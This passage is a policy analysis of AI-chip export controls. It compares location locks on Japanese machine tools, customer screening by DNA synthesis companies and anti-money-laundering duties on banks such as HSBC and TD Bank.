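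### Why the machine locks survived

Customers' dislike of location limits doesn't explain the difference. Owners of machine tools have at least as much reason to complain as drone pilots, since a lock can stop their whole business. DJI also dominated its market, so few customers would have left over a geofence it had imposed for years.

Liability explains more of the difference between machine tool makers and drone makers. A Japanese exporter has to answer to METI when a customer breaks a promise about a machine, and its duties are growing. METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025) describes a new duty to apply for a licence when exporters themselves judge that an unlisted product, such as an ordinary machine tool, is likely to help make conventional weapons. METI also concedes there that exporters find it increasingly hard to check how customers use such goods, so these makers benefit from a device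 that reports when a machine has moved. By contrast, the law mainly holds the pilot responsible when a drone flies over an airport.

Some sales of machine tools also depend on the lock, because since 2014 makers have been legally able to stock controlled machines with dealers in much of Asia only if the machines have detectors. No American sale of a DJI drone depended on geofencing, and keeping it would probably not have improved DJI's standing in Washington, where officials worried more about Chinese technology than about careless pilots. Within a year, the US communications regulator had banned new foreign-made drones, partly to build up American manufacturers, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*.

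DJI probably introduced its flight limits to forestall stricter rules (F). In 2015 regulators were still deciding how to treat small drones, and a company with built-in limits could make a good case for leniency. Once Remote ID was in force, DJI had little left to gain from making that case, but it still had to maintain the maps and handle pilots' requests to unlock zones. Nvidia could similarly lose its reason for location checks if Congress drops the Chip Security Act and the investigations end, unless export licences come to depend on the checks.

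### How AI chips differ

AI chips are far easier to smuggle than the machines Toshiba sold. The 1981 machines cost about $20 per kilogram, or roughly $70 in today's money. A rack of Nvidia's newest chips costs about $3.8 million and weighs nearly two tonnes, or about $1,900 per kilogram. A smuggler can also take the rack apart and ship it in boxes.

There are also too many chips for technicians to unlock each one in person, as DMG Mori's staff do with machines, but chips are installed in large groups, so one visit could cover many of them. At the price Megaspeed paid for its racks, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter is equivalent to about two million chips. If every site held 10,000 chips, 200 visits would cover the quarter's output.

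A motion sensor suits a machine that stays bolted to the floor. Data-centre staff regularly swap faulty parts and send them away for repair, so a similar lock on AI chips would keep tripping. False alarms would be expensive, because a site that rents out 10,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour loses $480,000 for each day it stands idle.

The machine tool's sensor and lock are both on the machine, so a thief who stole the maker's codes could use them to unlock machines but not to stop them. That protection would be hard to build into chips. A chip that shut down whenever it got no reply from a distant server would lack it, so Nvidia's objection to kill switches is stronger for chips than the Japanese experience with machine tools might suggest.

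Resale is probably easier to control for chips than for machine tools. Machine tools can work for decades, and METI's 2025 changes tighten the checks on used machines up to 20 years old. A maker may have to keep answering requests for codes long after the original buyer has gone. Most AI chips are out of date within five or six years, so a lock would not have to hold for as long.

Of the differences between chips and machine tools, remote use is the hardest for a location limit to overcome. A foreign navy that rents time on a milling machine in Japan still has to get the propeller out of the country, and customs officers can stop it at the port, but a company that rents a chip in Malaysia can download a finished model to China in minutes.

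## Customer screening by DNA makers and banks

A location lock can't stop a customer from misusing a machine without moving it, so to prevent that, the seller has to find out who is buying and why. Companies that make DNA to order began screening customers voluntarily, partly to avoid badly written laws. Banks are legally required to screen theirs, and those with the worst failures have paid billions of dollars in penalties.

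### What DNA makers screen

A biologist who needs a gene can enter its sequence on a company's website and receive the DNA by post. Nearly all orders are harmless, and many are for research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. But in 2002 scientists in New York State showed they could make poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA, without a live sample.

DNA makers can screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, called a sequence of concern, staff check whether the customer works at the institution they named, whether that institution does biological research, and whether the customer has published relevant work. Most customers whose orders match are probably honest, because vaccine researchers also need DNA from dangerous viruses.

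### How voluntary screening began

In June 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. Some DNA makers were already screening orders by then. The fragment was harmless, since the whole genome has about 185,000 letters, but the story embarrassed the industry. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the founders wanted to reduce misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened.

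Since 2004, anyone in the United States who makes smallpox virus without permission has faced at least 25 years in prison. Congress defined the virus so loosely that the law arguably also covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA makers worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious crime. Preventing stricter rules (F) was therefore an explicit motive from the start.

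The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 a group of German companies was finishing a code of conduct under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a fully automated check against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences. This check was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics attacked the proposal, and its backers withdrew it by September.

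That November the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol kept human experts in the screening process. Members agreed to screen every order, verify anyone buying a controlled sequence, refuse and report suspicious orders, and keep records for eight years. The attempt to lower the standard failed even though no law prohibited it, probably because a few well-known companies dominated the market and none wanted to look careless.

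GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that the consortium's five founders made 80 percent of all synthesised genes. That figure leaves out the shorter pieces of DNA that most vendors sold. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Before joining, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but the consortium did not require retesting afterwards.

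### What a check costs

Customer checks cost much more than sequence checks. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite British estimates for gene-length orders:

| Cost per order | Checking the sequence | Checking the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Orders that the software flags | £0.53 | £73 |

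If companies spent money on customer checks only for flagged orders, the software would be flagging about one order in 77 (73 / 0.95). The real share of flagged orders is probably lower, because companies also run basic checks on other customers.

If a gene sold for £80, an invented price, routine screening would cost about 1.3 percent of the revenue, but screening a flagged order would cost 92 percent. The company bears that cost even if the customer turns out to be a vaccine researcher, so it has a reason to set its software to flag fewer orders or to stop selling sequences that trigger flags.

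AI could make these checks cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave 41 customer profiles to five language models and two human experts. The best model was about as accurate as the experts (90 percent against 89) and cost $1.18 per customer, including a human review, compared with $14.04 for the experts alone. The experts were co-authors of the study rather than trained screeners, so the comparison may favor the model. In a separate trial, eight of ten AI set-ups cleared an invented company that resembled a real Belgian one. Chip smugglers also use plausible shell companies, so suppliers of AI computing should be careful about automating the same work.

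### Why DNA makers ask for regulation

A company that doesn't screen saves this money and can ship sooner. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that companies that screen may lose customers who want fast delivery and few questions. A company that screens carefully also can't easily use that to attract customers, because outsiders have no agreed way to verify that its screening works.

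DNA makers have therefore asked Congress to regulate them, which is unusual. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter from June, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Franz, Hovde and Weathers argue in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that a uniform rule would let companies compete on equal terms, and that free screening software has made compliance cheaper.

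The larger companies also have a more self-interested reason to want a rule. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that a rule could entrench them, because they can absorb compliance costs more easily than small competitors. The larger companies already pay for screening, so a well-enforced rule would mostly raise their competitors' costs. Nvidia, by contrast, has no large American rival that undercuts it by skipping checks, and it fears that a mandate would put off foreign buyers.

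Franz and colleagues cite a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits. Any such figure depends on guesses about how likely an attack is. The benefits also go almost entirely to the public, so even if the estimate is right, it gives a DNA company no financial reason to screen.

### What happened when researchers tested it

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested DNA providers' screening by ordering DNA that the companies should have refused to send. According to an opinion article in DC Journal, two graduate students ran the test under FBI oversight. They sent 38 providers lightly disguised orders for parts of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and 36 of them shipped the DNA.

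Twelve of the 13 consortium members in the test (92 percent) failed it. By subtraction, so did 24 of the 25 other providers (96 percent). Membership made almost no difference, at least against disguised orders. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, wrote in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that getting such DNA without authorisation should be "exceedingly hard".

Even so, screening would still stop someone who ordered a dangerous sequence openly, and the software has improved. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated programs on dangerous sequences that AI had altered. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Horvitz did not test the companies' own screening, so it is unclear how many companies run the better versions.

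So a DNA maker that joined the consortium in 2010 could have truthfully said for years that it followed the industry's protocol, without knowing that its screening was easy to defeat. AI computing suppliers that promise to vet customers could have the same problem unless someone occasionally tests them with fake customers.

### Rules in the United States, Britain and Europe

American guidance on screening was voluntary from 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have required recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screened, but it relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, which the White House published on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

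NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also vet their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to suppliers, something the consortium never did routinely.

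The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A research institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. So universities have a strong reason to make their staff use approved suppliers. Suppliers have a reason to seek approval because federally funded researchers buy a very large share of the gene-length DNA sold in the United States. A similar condition would put less pressure on AI chipmakers, since their main customers are hyperscalers that don't depend on research grants.

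The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only private customers can operate without screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays further criticisms from Science magazine. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy applies only to new laboratory machines for making DNA, not to the many older ones already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

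Bills in both houses of Congress would cover private buyers too. Senator Tom Cotton, who also sponsors the Chip Security Act, introduced the Senate version in January 2026 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. NTI hopes that the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, will combine the two bills and pass them early.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a screening law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening throughout the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the proposal in 2027.

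National rules can reach foreign suppliers if enough of their customers live in the country. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and argue that a law covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to screen to keep selling there. Market access (M) would then be their main incentive, as it is for neoclouds that need American chips.

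### What banks have to do

American banks have had to keep records for investigators since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Today their duties begin with **customer identification**. A bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must generally also identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it.

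The bank then monitors the account for as long as it stays open. Software flags unusual patterns, such as a small shop suddenly depositing large amounts of cash, and staff investigate the alerts. If they can't find an innocent explanation, the bank files a **suspicious activity report** with the Treasury Department. The law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report and protects the bank from lawsuits over it.

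Banks can't safely plead ignorance as exporters sometimes can. A bank breaks the law if it fails to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, even if nobody can show that it knew about a particular criminal. Monitoring becomes worthwhile for a cloud provider once the law punishes a failure to monitor, as American law does for banks.

### HSBC and TD Bank

In December 2012 HSBC, a British bank, agreed to pay $1.92 billion in forfeiture and civil penalties after Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through its American business. That business had given Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor over $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges and later dropped them. A congressional report in 2016 found that senior officials had rejected a recommendation to prosecute, partly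 because they feared the effect on the financial system.

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 and paid about $3.09 billion, after agencies credited some payments against each other. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. For about six years, the bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion. One network gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. According to prosecutors, its leader favoured TD because the bank's policies were the most permissive.

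TD's penalty was about 4.6 times the sum that the three networks moved, and HSBC's was about 2.2 times the drug money. A bank also keeps only a small part of the money it handles. If it earned 1 percent on laundered funds (an invented figure), a penalty at TD's rate would wipe out the expected profit if the chance of punishment were above about 0.2 percent (1 / 460). For a chip designer with a 75 percent margin facing the statutory maximum, that threshold is 37.5 percent.

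Even without profiting from launderers, TD could gain from weak controls by spending less on compliance. Prosecutors said that it had held its compliance budget flat while its business and its risks grew. If a sound programme would have cost $300 million more a year, again an invented figure, TD would have saved $3 billion over ten years, roughly as much as the penalties. Regulators also capped the size of TD's American retail banks, and the lost growth may have cost the company more than the fines.

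Penalties for other offences can be even larger. BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for handling payments that broke American sanctions.

### How much crime this prevents

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that financial institutions in the United States and Canada spent $61 billion preventing financial crime in 2023. The company benefits from a high estimate, but banks clearly spend billions.

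The benefits of banks' compliance spending are much harder to determine. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion a year and that authorities seized perhaps 0.2 percent of it, or $3.2 billion. Ronald Pol, a researcher who studies money-laundering policy, argued in 2020 that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount of criminal money recovered.

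Seizures are a poor measure of the whole system because they miss crimes that people were deterred from attempting and cases that banks' reports helped to solve. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent of them had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. So the reports are useful to investigators, but nobody has shown that they prevent enough crime to justify the cost.

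### Too many reports and too few customers

A bank may face a huge fine for missing a money launderer but loses only a little staff time by filing an unnecessary report. Suppose a report costs $100 to file and failing to file one could bring a $10 million penalty. The bank should report any customer who has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that penalty (100 / 10,000,000). Investigators then receive a mass of reports about innocent people. The economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf" and concluded that raising fines can leave the authorities with less useful information.

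American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, reported in 2018 that 19 banks had spent about $2.4 billion the previous year, reviewed 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, they spent about $94,000 for each report that led to a follow-up. This overstates the cost of a useful report, because the spending also covered other duties and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

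The new American DNA policy could produce the same glut of reports, because verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. A rule requiring chip suppliers to report every failed location check could do the same.

Banks also protect themselves by **de-risking**, which means dropping a whole class of customers instead of judging them one by one. In 2013 the British bank Barclays moved to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on to receive money from relatives abroad. The US Treasury reported in 2023 that small money-transfer firms, charities working abroad and banks in poorer countries were losing accounts this way, and that low profits were a main reason.

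Closing the accounts of a whole class of customers can be rational for a bank even when nearly all of them are honest. Suppose each customer brings in $1,000 of profit a year but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000 per customer. Unless the bank can vet them for less than $1,000 each, it does better to close all the accounts, including those of the 9,999 in every 10,000 who are honest.

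DNA screening could exclude honest people too. Acelas and colleagues note that researchers with few public records, such as students, staff at new companies and scientists in poorer countries, face longer checks.

### What carries over to AI computing

| | DNA makers | Banks | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | At least dozens | Over 4,000 insured banks in the United States | A few leading chip designers, many resellers and neoclouds |
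| Size of a sale | Often under $100 | From a few dollars to millions | Millions of dollars for a rack |
| Moving to a lax seller | Easy | Fairly easy | Hard for new chips, easier for rented ones |
| What the seller sees | The sequence it makes | Every payment through the account | Designer: its own sales; cloud provider: hours and power, but not content |
| Harm to outsiders | Very rare, but possibly a pandemic | Frequent, mostly from the underlying crimes | Uncertain and hard to trace to one sale |

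Vetting is much more affordable for AI suppliers because their orders are larger. A $100,000 investigation costs less than 3 percent of the price of one of the racks Megaspeed ordered, while checking one flagged DNA order can cost most of what the order sells for. A chip supplier can't argue, as DNA makers do, that vetting a large order costs too much, though a cloud provider could argue this about someone renting one chip for an afternoon.

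A refused DNA buyer can try another company the same day, and the second company may never learn about the refusal. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes a network in which providers could share information under a safe harbour that protects them from liability. American banks already have such protection when they share suspicions about money laundering. AI suppliers could use the same arrangement. Megaspeed's records list a large order through Aivres a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and a shared warning might have prevented the order. Without legal protection, suppliers that agreed to refuse the same customer could face trouble with competition regulators.

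Fining companies after a failure works better for banks than for DNA makers. Money laundering is common enough for regulators to find failures regularly, and large banks can pay the fines. A small DNA company that contributed to a pandemic would go bankrupt before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it careful enough, and somebody has to test its screening beforehand. Nvidia could pay a very large fine, but it would be hard to show that a particular chip had contributed to a weapon or a cyberattack, so it is easier to punish a chip supplier for inadequate checks than for the harm that follows.

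Chipmakers have less information to screen with than DNA makers or banks, which limits the comparison. A DNA maker can recognise a dangerous order from the sequence, but one H200 is the same as any other, so a chipmaker can judge only the customer. A bank can also correct a mistaken first impression because it watches the account for years, whereas Nvidia may see nothing after delivery unless the buyer runs Nvidia's software. Cloud providers are more like banks because they have a continuing relationship with customers and can cut them off. A duty to maintain an adequate monitoring programme would therefore suit them better than it would suit a chip designer.

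Banking has a rule for sellers who are several steps from the user. Many banks handle payments for other banks' customers, whom they never meet. Since the 2001 Patriot Act, American banks have had to check the foreign banks they serve this way and, in riskier cases, ask which other banks use the account. HSBC's American business got into trouble partly because it trusted its Mexican affiliate. Congress could similarly require Nvidia to check how its neocloud customers vet their tenants, without requiring it to identify every tenant itself.

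Such a duty would be easier to enforce than DNA screening or banking law because it would cover most of the world's advanced AI chips by binding only a few chip designers. Five companies made 80 percent of synthesised genes but still worried about being undercut, and bank supervisors have to watch thousands of institutions. But if the penalties were as heavy as those for banks, Nvidia might stop selling to small neoclouds in Southeast Asia, at least while chips are scarce.
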